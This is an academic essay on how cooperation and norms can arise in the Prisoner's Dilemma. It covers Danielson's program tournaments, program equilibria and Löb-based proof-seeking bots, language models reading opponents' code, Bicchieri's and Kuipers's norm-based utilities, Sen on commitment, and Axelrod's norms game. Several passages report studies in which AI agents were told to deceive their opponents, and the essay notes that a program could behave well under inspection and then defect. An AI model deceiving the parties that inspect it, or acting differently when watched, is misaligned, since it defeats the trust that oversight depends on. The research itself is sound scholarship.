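In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson turned these dispositions into computer programs and entered them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The programs could read and run one another before they moved. Each disposition is therefore a definite piece of code that other programs can inspect and that its designer can test to see how well it does.

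Four of the possible programs matter most here. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and an unconditional defector always defects. A conditional cooperator, which is close to Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with any program that would cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other program would both cooperate in return and defect if the reciprocal cooperator defected. The table gives the row program's points in the standard matrix.

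| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |

The conditional and reciprocal cooperators cooperate with themselves and with each other, and a defector can exploit neither. They differ only in how they treat the unconditional cooperator. The conditional cooperator cooperates because its opponent will cooperate too, while the reciprocal cooperator defects because its opponent will cooperate regardless. Danielson argues for the reciprocal cooperator because it does better than the conditional cooperator against the unconditional cooperator and equally well against the other opponents.

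A population of conditional cooperators can also become vulnerable to defectors over time. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) points out that where everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn as much as conditional ones, so nothing stops their numbers from drifting upwards. In the standard matrix, a lone defector earns 4 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each conditional one. Once more than two thirds of the population cooperate unconditionally, the defector averages more than the 3 points that everyone else gets. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this drift by giving unconditional cooperators nothing.

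### Is the reciprocal cooperator moral?

Danielson called one of his chapters "A moral monster?", which is a reasonable question to ask about the reciprocal cooperator. The program does accept a real constraint, because when it meets another reciprocal cooperator it gives up the extra point that defecting would immediately bring. But it treats the most generous program in the tournament worse than it treats any other cooperator, because that program is generous.

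A defender of the reciprocal cooperator could repeat Axelrod's point that unconditional cooperation rewards exploiters, and add that someone has to discourage it. This defense is less convincing because the reciprocal cooperator itself gains from exploiting unconditional cooperators. A fixed program also can't learn from being exploited, so exploitation can reduce unconditional cooperation only by driving out the programs that practice it.

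The result is awkward for Gauthier, who tried to justify moral constraint by showing that it benefits those who adopt it. By that test, the reciprocal cooperator does better than the constrained maximizer. Either it is acceptable to exploit people who will not retaliate, or a disposition needs more than a good score to count as moral. Most people would accept the second answer, so tournament results alone cannot provide the justification for morality that Gauthier sought in rational choice.

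Whether a reciprocal cooperator benefits from exploiting unconditional cooperators depends on which other programs it meets. A hypothetical program, the protector, cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The reciprocal cooperator gains 1 point from each unconditional cooperator it exploits but loses 2 with each protector, because they both defect when they could both have cooperated. Exploitation then raises its score only if unconditional cooperators outnumber protectors by more than two to one.

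Glass ran a tournament with strategies of both kinds. The nine entries were short documents in ordinary English. In each encounter, one player held an endowment of 60 and could split it equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, read both players' documents and decided what the holder's strategy required. Each player in a pair took a turn as holder. After an adjustment that makes each extra unit worth a little less, the payoffs had the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma: 7.55 for keeping everything when the partner shared, 6.87 when both shared, 4.11 when both kept everything, and 3.43 for sharing when the partner kept everything.

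A strategy called Mirror, which shared with anyone who would share with it, won with 59.06 points. Cooperation Coalition came second with 59.01. It took from unconditional sharers and from anyone else who seemed to subsidise defectors, so it resembled Danielson's reciprocal cooperator but was harsher. Chivalry, which treated each partner as that partner would treat an unconditional sharer, came third with 57.65. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took came last. Cooperation Coalition gained 2.71 points by exploiting four other entries but lost 2.76 because Chivalry refused to share with it, which was just enough to keep it from winning the tournament.

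Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. About 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with Cooperation Coalition established and the unconditional sharers almost gone. In the rest, Chivalry survived and the unconditional sharers kept about a sixth of the population. Two other language models each agreed with at least 78 of Claude's 81 decisions, so changing the model would probably affect the scores little. The choice of the nine strategies affects them a great deal. For example, adding one more protector would have put Cooperation Coalition further behind Mirror.

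### Why keep to the disposition?

Suppose a constrained maximizer has convinced her partner that she will cooperate, and the partner has committed to cooperating too. She can now get 4 points by defecting, instead of the 3 she would get by cooperating. It is hard to see why a rational, self-interested agent would not take the extra point.

Gauthier's answer was that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Duncan MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* separates these two claims, and the second may not follow from the first. A shopkeeper might benefit from being disposed to chase every thief into heavy traffic, since thieves would then stay away, but it does not follow that chasing a thief who has taken a bar of chocolate is sensible. The problem also affects the initial commitment, because a partner who can foresee that the agent will reconsider at the last moment has no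 reason to commit himself.

Danielson's programs avoid this difficulty because they do not reconsider their strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, rather than as an intention that a player can drop. The designer chooses the program before the game, when choosing a cooperative one brings the higher payoff.

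This is a good answer for machines, but it changes the conclusion. The argument now shows that a self-interested designer can have reason to build an agent that cooperates, not that cooperating is rational for the agent itself. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) accept a similar limit on later work of this kind, which assumes rational designers and leaves open how the agent should reason. The original objection would apply again to an agent that could rewrite its own code just before moving.

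### How to stop two programs waiting for each other

A conditional cooperator has to determine what the other program would do, and the other program may have to do the same. If each begins by running the other, neither finishes. The rules can also fail to determine the moves. If two programs each copy the other's move, both could cooperate or both could defect, and if one copies while the other does the opposite, no pair of moves fits both rules. Danielson wrote approximate versions of his conditional and reciprocal cooperators that cooperate with their own copies, but they could not be paired with every possible program.

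Nigel Howard, probably the first person to study such strategies systematically, avoided the loop by putting the players on different levels. Column chooses one of four responses to Row's move: always cooperate, always defect, copy it or do the opposite. Row then chooses a move for each response. Suppose Column copies and Row cooperates only with a copier. Both then cooperate and get 3. If Column switches to any other response, Row defects and Column gets at most 1. If Row instead defects against a copier, Column defects too and Row gets 1. Neither can gain by changing, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Row's strategy is in effect Danielson's reciprocal cooperation. The scheme's weakness is that someone has to decide which player gets which level.

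Programs of equal standing don't need levels. In the simplest method, a program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard), Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz all described versions of it between 1984 and 2004. If both players submit this program, they both get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, even though the game is still one-shot and its payoffs are unchanged.

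This approach works only if the two programs match exactly. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems, each with $10,000 to give away. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both fund global warming, they get 40,000 units each, and if both clean streets, they get 30,000, but each does better by cleaning streets whatever the other does. Their programs would probably differ because their towns are different, so a program that checks for exact copies would defect.

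Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but each has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain ends after about a hundred steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each one before it copies that move, so both players cooperate. A constant defector gains little from the 1% of unconditional cooperation. It averages 1.03 points against this program in the standard matrix, far below the 3 it could get by cooperating.

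A third kind of program searches through all proofs up to some length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows why two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other's decision before it can make its own.

Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If C had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof they need and cooperate, making C true. A suitable proof system can work this out from the source code, so it can prove "if C is provable, then C is true". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So C has a proof, and if the length limit is high enough, both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. Neither has to run the other,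 so the endless loop never begins. A defector can't fool such a program, because a sound proof system never proves anything false.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also worked out how eight programs would play against each other, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under one assumption about that problem, every population ended in full cooperation, and under the opposite assumption, 96% did.

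In most of these populations, unconditional cooperators survived alongside the proof-seeking program, which cooperates with them as Danielson's conditional cooperator does. PrudentBot, a program from 2014, is closer to his reciprocal cooperator because it also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. If the opponent is itself a proof-seeker, PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for this additional proof, because it has to prove that the opponent's search will fail.

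### How well can agents be read?

All these solutions give each program the other's complete source code. Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that received only a probability for each possible opponent. Each program cooperated if the probability that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with met a threshold. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. With a threshold of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50%, the transparency needed was 0.14 or less, and programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

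The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can always change what their programs do without changing what their opponents observe, the only stable outcomes in which each player submits a single program are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, a program might behave perfectly on every test its opponent runs and then defect in the real game. Gauthier's translucent people have the same problem. A straightforward maximizer gains whenever someone mistakes him for a constrained one, so he has good reason to learn to look trustworthy.

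Even an opponent's complete source code is of little use to a program that can't understand it. Glass reports that in a 2013 tournament whose programs could read one another's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models may do better, because they can estimate what code does without a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program.

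Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read such programs. They gave them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices. An error rate of 12% would be low enough for constraint to be advantageous in the calculation above, although the model was judging one fixed behaviour, not an opponent trying to deceive it.

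In a second experiment, pairs of Kimi K2 agents wrote Python programs to play for them. Each match lasted ten rounds, with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The programs could read each other's code during play, and after every match the agents saw their opponent's program and rewrote their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their points, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran ten series of ten matches for each pairing. The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. In a simulated population, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist once they were common.

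The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, so much of this cooperation could have arisen without the programs reading each other's code.

Glass's tournament is a better test of reading, since its strategies had no past moves to rely on. When Mirror met a copy of itself, each would share only if the other would, so the text allowed either both sharing or both taking. Claude, which read the two documents, decided that they would share, so the cooperation came from Claude's judgement.

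## Norms written into the payoffs

Danielson's programs cooperated because of how they responded to one another, and their payoffs stayed those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A designer can instead change the payoffs, so that the agent still picks the move with the higher expected utility but gains utility from keeping to a norm. Two proposals of this kind start from the same matrix, but one produces an agent that cooperates if it expects its partner to cooperate, and the other produces an agent that cooperates with anyone.

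### What makes a rule a social norm

*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), describes two expectations on which a social norm depends. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough other people follow the rule, and a normative expectation is the belief that enough of them expect one to follow it. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies and would prefer to follow it if they held both expectations. These expectations are enough for some members, because they think it is reasonable for people to expect them to follow the rule. Other members follow it only if they also believe that people might reward or punish them.

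A norm also differs from a habit because the preference for following it is conditional. Bicchieri would keep brushing her teeth if everyone else stopped, but she would not ask for a salary that reflected her education if she expected her colleagues to follow a seniority rule.

On this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay. A visitor might never have seen anyone return a favour, yet the norm of returning favours explains why they worked at night.

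People can also misjudge what others would do. In the early 1970s, researchers in Oregon asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A group like this may fail to follow a norm that every member is willing to follow.

### Bicchieri's utility function

Bicchieri turns the definition into a formula, which applies once a player's expectations satisfy the two conditions. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, print it in this form:

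U_i(s) = π_i(s) − k_i · max_(s₋ⱼ ∈ L₋ⱼ) max_(m ≠ j) { π_m(N_j(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − π_m(s), 0 }

Here s is the set of moves the players make, and π_i(s) is player i's material payoff. Player j breaks the norm, s₋ⱼ stands for the other players' moves, and N_j(s₋ⱼ) is the move the norm prescribes for j in response to them. L₋ⱼ is the set of others' moves for which the norm prescribes anything for j. The expression in curly brackets is what another player, m, loses because j broke the norm. The number k_i ≥ 0 measures how much player i cares about the norm. A player's utility is her material payoff minus k times the largest loss that a breach causes to anyone but the norm-breaker. The outer maximum matters only when more than one player could count as the norm-breaker, which never happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

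Suppose the norm tells each player to cooperate with a cooperator and gives no instruction about how to treat a defector. If both cooperate, nobody has broken it. If both defect, nobody has broken it either, because it did not apply. If Row defects on a cooperating Column, Column gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3, so Row's utility is 4 − 3k. As printed, the formula charges the victim as well, because Bicchieri assumes that people who care about a norm also dislike suffering from a breach. Column's utility is therefore 0 − 3k. If both players have the same k, the standard matrix becomes:

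| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | −3k, 4 − 3k |
| **Row defects** | 4 − 3k, −3k | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 3 > 4 − 3k, that is, when k > 1/3. In general, k must be greater than the defector's gain divided by the victim's loss, (T − R)/(R − S). Against a defector, defecting is still better for any k. When both players have a k above 1/3, the game is therefore a coordination game like the Stag Hunt, with two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If either player's k is lower, that player defects whatever the other does, and a partner who foresees this defects too.

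A norm follower cooperates only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate, and the threshold depends on k. When k = 2/3, exploiting a cooperator is worth 2 and being exploited is worth −2. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so cooperating is better when p is above 3/4. A player who felt the same guilt about exploiting others but no extra distress at being exploited would need only p above 1/2. In general, the printed formula requires p > 1/2 + 1/(6k), so a player will not cooperate with a partner who is more likely than not to defect, however much the player cares about the norm. By this formula, the landlords would all have defected, because they thought that only half of their peers would act as they did.

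Bicchieri understates this requirement in her example, which uses payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0 with k = 2. She concludes that a player will cooperate if the player thinks her partner is more likely than not to care enough about the norm. With those numbers, being exploited is worth −4 and exploiting is worth 0, so the player must think the probability that her partner cares enough is above 5/7.

### Norm followers, altruists and kind people

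Several motives could lead a person to cooperate in a one-shot game, and Bicchieri separates them by how a person with each motive would rank the four outcomes. The altruist in the table cares only about satisfying the partner's desires and believes the partner is selfish.

| Motive | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow self-interest | Exploiting the partner | Both cooperate | Both defect | Being exploited |
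| Benevolence | Both cooperate | Both defect | Being exploited | Exploiting the partner |
| Pure altruism | Being exploited | Both cooperate | Both defect | Exploiting the partner |
| Following a norm | Both cooperate | Both defect | Exploiting the partner | Being exploited |

In the standard matrix, the formula gives the last row only when k is above 1. When k is between 1/3 and 1, a norm follower likes mutual cooperation best but still prefers exploiting her partner to mutual defection.

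Bicchieri suggests an experiment to tell benevolence from norm following. The experimenter first finds people who cooperate whenever they expect their partner to. Each of them then plays again, knowing that the partner will have to make the opposite move, so one of the two must exploit the other. A benevolent person would rather be the victim, if she doesn't lose too much by it. A person who was only following a norm has no reason to accept that role. The formula gives the same result. It subtracts 3k from both players' payoffs after a breach, so a norm follower is 4 points better off as the exploiter than as the victim, however much she cares about the norm.

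That result is odd for a theory of moral motivation because it makes committing a wrong exactly as unpleasant as suffering one. A later version, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso also describe, counts only the other players' losses, measured against what those players expected to receive. The norm also has no effect when the player does not expect everyone else to follow some rule. The earlier version left these expectations outside the formula.

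### Kuipers's trustworthy robots

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted a utility function for machines that drive cars or look after elderly people. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018) he argues that societies prosper through cooperation, that cooperation requires trust, and that morality is one way a society encourages its members to be trustworthy. He takes trust to mean accepting vulnerability because of positive expectations of someone else. An agent that maximises only its own reward will exploit that vulnerability, and people will stop trusting it.

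*Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) applies this to the two prisoners, who face sentences of 0, 1, 3 or 4 years. Counting each year as −1 gives the following matrix.

| | Partner stays silent (C) | Partner testifies (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays silent (C)** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Testifies (D)** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

This is the standard matrix with 4 subtracted from every number, so the two proposals can be compared directly. Kuipers adds 1 to a player's utility for cooperating, because cooperation demonstrates trustworthiness, and subtracts 1 for defecting.

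| | Partner stays silent (C) | Partner testifies (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays silent (C)** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **Testifies (D)** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

After the change, if the partner stays silent, staying silent is worth 0 and testifying is worth −1. If the partner testifies, staying silent is worth −3 and testifying is worth −4. Cooperation is better in both cases, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The change works because it raises the payoff for cooperation by 2 relative to defection, which is more than greed (T − R) or fear (P − S), each worth 1. Adding any amount above 1/2 to the payoff for cooperation and subtracting the same amount from the payoff for defection would have been enough.

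Kuipers's agent cooperates with everybody, unlike Bicchieri's norm follower, who defects when she expects defection. This makes it closer to Danielson's unconditional cooperator than to any of his conditional ones. Two of Kuipers's agents have an advantage over two norm followers who doubt each other, because they never get stuck in mutual defection. But a selfish partner can exploit the agent every time. The agent will serve four years while the partner goes free, and its utility function assigns this outcome a higher value than serving three years after testifying.

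The new payoffs also remove trust from the agent's decision. In the original game, a prisoner who stays silent makes himself vulnerable in the hope that his partner will also stay silent. With the new payoffs, he would stay silent even if he were certain of betrayal, so he needs no positive expectations of his partner. Kuipers says that agents need to estimate how trustworthy their partners are, and compares this to judging an opponent's willingness to bluff in poker, but the new matrix does not include such an estimate. It describes a trustworthy agent, but a full model would also need the agent to know whom to trust.

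The bonus can also be too small. If the judge multiplies every sentence by ten, greed and fear are worth 10 each, a difference of 2 can't outweigh them, and defection is again the better move. Bicchieri's threshold stays at 1/3 because her penalty is proportional to the harm. A fixed bonus is easier to program, but a designer would have to reset it whenever the stakes changed.

Other models lie between these two. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes a model by Krupka and Weber that gives each action a number for how socially appropriate it is. This number is much like Kuipers's bonus, but it represents what people believe others would approve of. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) uses a utility function with two weights. The first sets how much norms matter compared with material payoffs, and the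 second divides the norm part between conforming to other people's beliefs and acting in line with one's own stated beliefs. Programmers can also use a term like Kuipers's as a reward while an agent is learning.

### Is it still a Prisoner's Dilemma?

A game theorist may object that neither proposal solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each replaces it with an easier game. Ken Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the game "trivial" and the attempts to refute it fallacious. In his view, the payoffs already include everything that matters to the players. If a prisoner would feel ashamed of testifying, the theorist should include that shame in the payoffs, and if the prisoner then stays silent, the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

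Aki Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, explains why a motive such as shame has to be included in the payoffs from the start. Modelling a game means writing down the players' moves, information and payoffs, and analysing it means working out what players with those payoffs will do. Someone who adds shame during the analysis has therefore changed the model. Lehtinen accepts this rule and agrees that players whose utilities really have the order T > R > P > S should defect.

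Binmore also makes the stronger claim that payoffs only record choices, which Lehtinen rejects. On Binmore's account, the theorist fills in the matrix by asking what Adam would do if he knew Eve would cooperate. If he would defect, the theorist writes a larger number for defecting. The theorist then asks what Adam would do if he knew Eve would defect. If Adam would defect in both cases, he will defect whatever he guesses about Eve, so it is a tautology that he defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

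Lehtinen replies that Adam never faces those choices in the game, because he has to move without knowing what Eve has done. If theorists may consult choices from outside the game, they could equally ask Adam to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and he would choose mutual cooperation. Daniel Hausman makes a related point in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015). Each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but no choice within the game could reveal this preference, because neither player controls the other's move. Hausman concludes that payoffs represent states of mind that help to explain choices.

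If payoffs only recorded choices, "nobody cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma" would be true by definition and would not explain anyone's reasons. If payoffs represent preferences, defection follows only if we also assume that a rational person never picks a move that is worse for her whatever the other player does. This principle is very plausible, but one can still question whether it accounts for everything that motivates people.

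Kuipers expects the complaint that he has changed the game and answers that "this is exactly the point". He thinks that when an agent maximises its utility and gets an obviously worse result than it could have had, the model has probably left out something important. He compares such a model to one a health insurer used, which measured how ill patients were by the cost of their treatment. Minority patients had received less treatment for the same illness, so the model rated them as less ill than they were.

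Kuipers's argument is too strong as a general test of models. Fishing fleets do exhaust their fishing grounds, and a model that predicts this may be accurate. The argument works better as advice to designers. A person's utilities describe what she already cares about, so a theorist can get them right or wrong, whereas a robot's utilities are up to its designer. Kuipers accepts that utility could represent sophisticated moral preferences, but complains that in practice it usually represents only the agent's own expected reward. Kuipers and Binmore can both be right, because Binmore's rule is that a theorist should include whatever the players care about, and it doesn't cover what a designer should make a robot care about.

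But including moral concerns in the payoffs does not always remove the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all achieve less than they would have otherwise. Conitzer and Oesterheld's two charitable funds, for example, faced a Prisoner's Dilemma even though their utilities already included their moral concerns.

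### Sen on commitment

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that one kind of moral motive does not belong among the preferences. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, you have sympathy with the victims, and helping them makes you feel better too. If hearing about it does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your motive is commitment. A person acting from commitment may knowingly choose something that leaves her worse off than she could have been.

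In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a committed player still prefers 4 points to 3 but cooperates anyway. Sen suggested in 1974 that players could act *as if* they had other preferences, such as wanting to cooperate provided the other did, or wanting to cooperate regardless. These are the structures of Bicchieri's and Kuipers's games. Two players who did this, and who trusted each other where necessary, would get 3 points each. If they had acted on their real preferences, they would get only 1 each, which is worse by those same preferences. Gauthier's constrained maximizer also keeps the same payoffs and changes only how she chooses.

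Lehtinen reports Binmore's reply that sympathy and commitment both belong in the payoffs. A theorist can always make the model's predictions correct by adding to the payoff for cooperation, but the payoff then no longer measures how well off the player is. In Kuipers's second matrix, a betrayed prisoner has a utility of −3, although he serves four years. Sen can say that the prisoner lost four years because he refused to do something he thought wrong, while the new matrix makes that sacrifice look a year smaller.

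A bonus can also be outweighed, as the tenfold sentences showed, while a committed person may refuse to weigh betrayal against anything. Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, comes closer to this by describing the norm as a constraint: "Don't rat on your partner!" An agent under a constraint does not consider testifying, so it is more dependable than an agent with a bonus but less able to recognise an exception, such as when silence would let an innocent person go to prison.

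Sen later gave another example, which Binmore has criticised. A polite dinner guest takes an apple if there are two in the bowl but takes nothing if there is only one. If the options are "an apple" and "nothing", no fixed ranking explains both choices. A defender of the payoffs can list "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome that the guest dislikes. A fixed ranking then explains both choices, but only someone who already knows the rule of manners would think to describe the outcomes that way. Payoffs can represent much moral behaviour in this way if the theorist already knows the moral rules involved.

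### What people do when the money stays the same

People often cooperate in games where defecting would earn them more. The psychologist Andrew Colman (2003) notes that players in experiments cooperate more, and earn more, than strictly rational players would. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 130 experimental conditions from 37 studies, the economist David Sally found that people cooperated 47.4% of the time on average. His figures cover repeated games and larger groups as well as one-shot two-player games. Cooperation rose by around 40 percentage points when players could talk to each other first, although promises should make no difference to players who care only about their points.

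These rates show that material payoffs alone don't determine what people do, but they don't show which other motive is at work. A better test keeps the payoffs fixed and changes something that should affect only the norm. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and Israeli pilots play a Prisoner's Dilemma of several rounds, which they called the Community Game for some players and the Wall Street Game for others. About two thirds of the students cooperated on the first move of the Community Game, compared with about a third in the Wall Street Game. People who knew the players failed to predict which of them would cooperate, and expected the name to matter much less than it did.

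Both proposals can explain this. The word "community" might make people want to cooperate more, like an increase in Kuipers's bonus, or it might lead them to expect cooperation from their partners, which is what matters to Bicchieri's norm follower. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues separated the two explanations in 2012, using the names Community Game and Stock Market Game. They too found more cooperation in the Community Game when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when only one player could choose, or when one player moved first and the other responded. If the name had made people value cooperation for its own sake, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too. They concluded that the name changes what people believe about each other. This favours Bicchieri's account of people but is no objection to Kuipers's proposal for robots.

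Bicchieri's theory also fits how people play repeated games of this kind. Cooperation usually starts high and falls steeply once some players defect. She attributes the fall to a change in expectations. A norm follower first assumes that her partners are probably norm followers too, but goes back to playing the original Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing some of them defect. A player with a fixed bonus for cooperating would keep cooperating even after others defected.

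The norm may also weaken. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) models large Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with players who weigh their own gain against a norm whose importance varies from round to round. The norm matters more to a player when she has just complied with it, and when a larger share of the people around her have complied. In Bicchieri's terms, k would rise and fall with recent experience.

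Binmore thinks economists have greatly exaggerated the evidence that people care about anything besides their own payoffs in these games. Cooperation would also fall if selfish players started out confused and gradually learned that defecting gives them a higher payoff. Learning probably accounts for part of the decline, but it cannot explain the difference between the Community Game and the Wall Street Game on the first move, when the students had the same payoffs and no experience of the game to learn from.

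## Norms kept up by punishment and reputation

Bicchieri's penalty and Kuipers's bonus affect only a player whose own utility includes them. Other people can give even a player who doesn't care about a norm a reason to follow it, either by punishing him for breaking it or by refusing to help him when he next needs it. But punishing takes effort, and the punisher is often not the victim, so a model of enforced norms has to explain why anyone would punish.

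### One round of the norms game

Axelrod took up this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). By his definition, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting differently. Unlike Bicchieri's norms, such a norm disappears when people stop following and enforcing it.

His norms game has 20 players. Each has a boldness and a vengefulness, both numbers from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh. In each round, every player gets one chance to defect. For each chance, the computer draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given other player will see the defection. The player knows S and defects if her boldness is greater than S. If she defects, she gains 3 points and each of the other 19 players loses 1. Anyone who sees her defect punishes her with a probability equal to his own vengefulness.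 Each time she is punished, she loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

Without punishment, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Each player gains 3 points by defecting, whatever the others do. But if all 20 defect, each ends the round with 3 − 19 = −16 points, compared with 0 if nobody defects.

Suppose that Ann's boldness is 4/7, everyone else's vengefulness is 2/7, and S is 0.3. Ann defects because her boldness is greater than S. On average, 5.7 of the other players see her and 1.6 of them punish her, so she gains 3 points and loses about 14.7. In general, she expects to lose 9 × 19 × S × V, or 171SV, where V is the others' vengefulness, so even a little vengefulness makes most defections unprofitable.

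After four rounds, the players reproduce. Those who scored at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below have none, and the rest have one. Small random mutations then change some of the offspring's traits.

At first boldness falls sharply, because bold players lose so many points to punishment. But vengeful players also lose points when they punish. If everyone's boldness is 4/7, a player sees about three defections a round and would lose about 6 points by punishing them all. A player who never punishes keeps those points and still benefits when others deter defectors. Forgiving players therefore outscore vengeful ones and have more offspring. Once few vengeful players are left, boldness raises a player's score again and the norm collapses. Punishment was meant to solve the original dilemma, but it creates a second one about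 who will do the punishing.

Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with nearly everyone bold and nobody vengeful, while players in the other three still showed very little boldness. He concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run, and later work has confirmed this.

### Punishing those who don't punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Players now also punish anyone they see letting a defection pass. As before, the punisher loses 2 points and the punished player loses 9. S, the chance of being seen, is also unchanged.

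Suppose Ben sees Ann defect. He saves 2 points by ignoring it, but each of the other 18 players may see him do so and punish him. His expected loss from being punished is 9 × 18 × S × V, or 162SV. If S and V are both 1/2, that is about 40 points, so punishing Ann is much better for him. In all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, vengefulness rose, boldness fell and the norm became established. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

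The metanorm seems to have the same problem as the norm, since punishing Ben also costs 2 points. Axelrod avoided this by giving each player a single level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment, so a player could not punish defectors while sparing those who let them off. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* finds that if the two tendencies can evolve separately, the willingness to punish non-punishers dies out. Treating them as one trait may be reasonable for people, if the same anger drives both. But the model depends heavily on this assumption, and a designer of artificial agents would have to build it in.

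### What happened in a longer run

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both of Axelrod's models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. In the first model, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had said. In the metanorm model, the norm was in place in nearly every run after 100 generations, when Axelrod had stopped, but in the long run it usually collapsed. The starting conditions did not affect the long-run result, because mutation can eventually take the population from any state to any other.

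The metanorm fails because its early success removes the selection pressure for vengefulness. When boldness is close to zero, hardly anyone defects, so a vengeful player scores the same as a forgiving one. Vengefulness then drifts up or down by chance. If it is low when a mutation brings defection back, there are too few punishers to stop defection from spreading.

The few defections that happen are also hard to see, and so are failures to punish them. If S is 0.01 and everyone else is fully vengeful, Ben would lose an average of 1.6 points by ignoring Ann's defection, which is less than the 2 points he would lose by punishing her.

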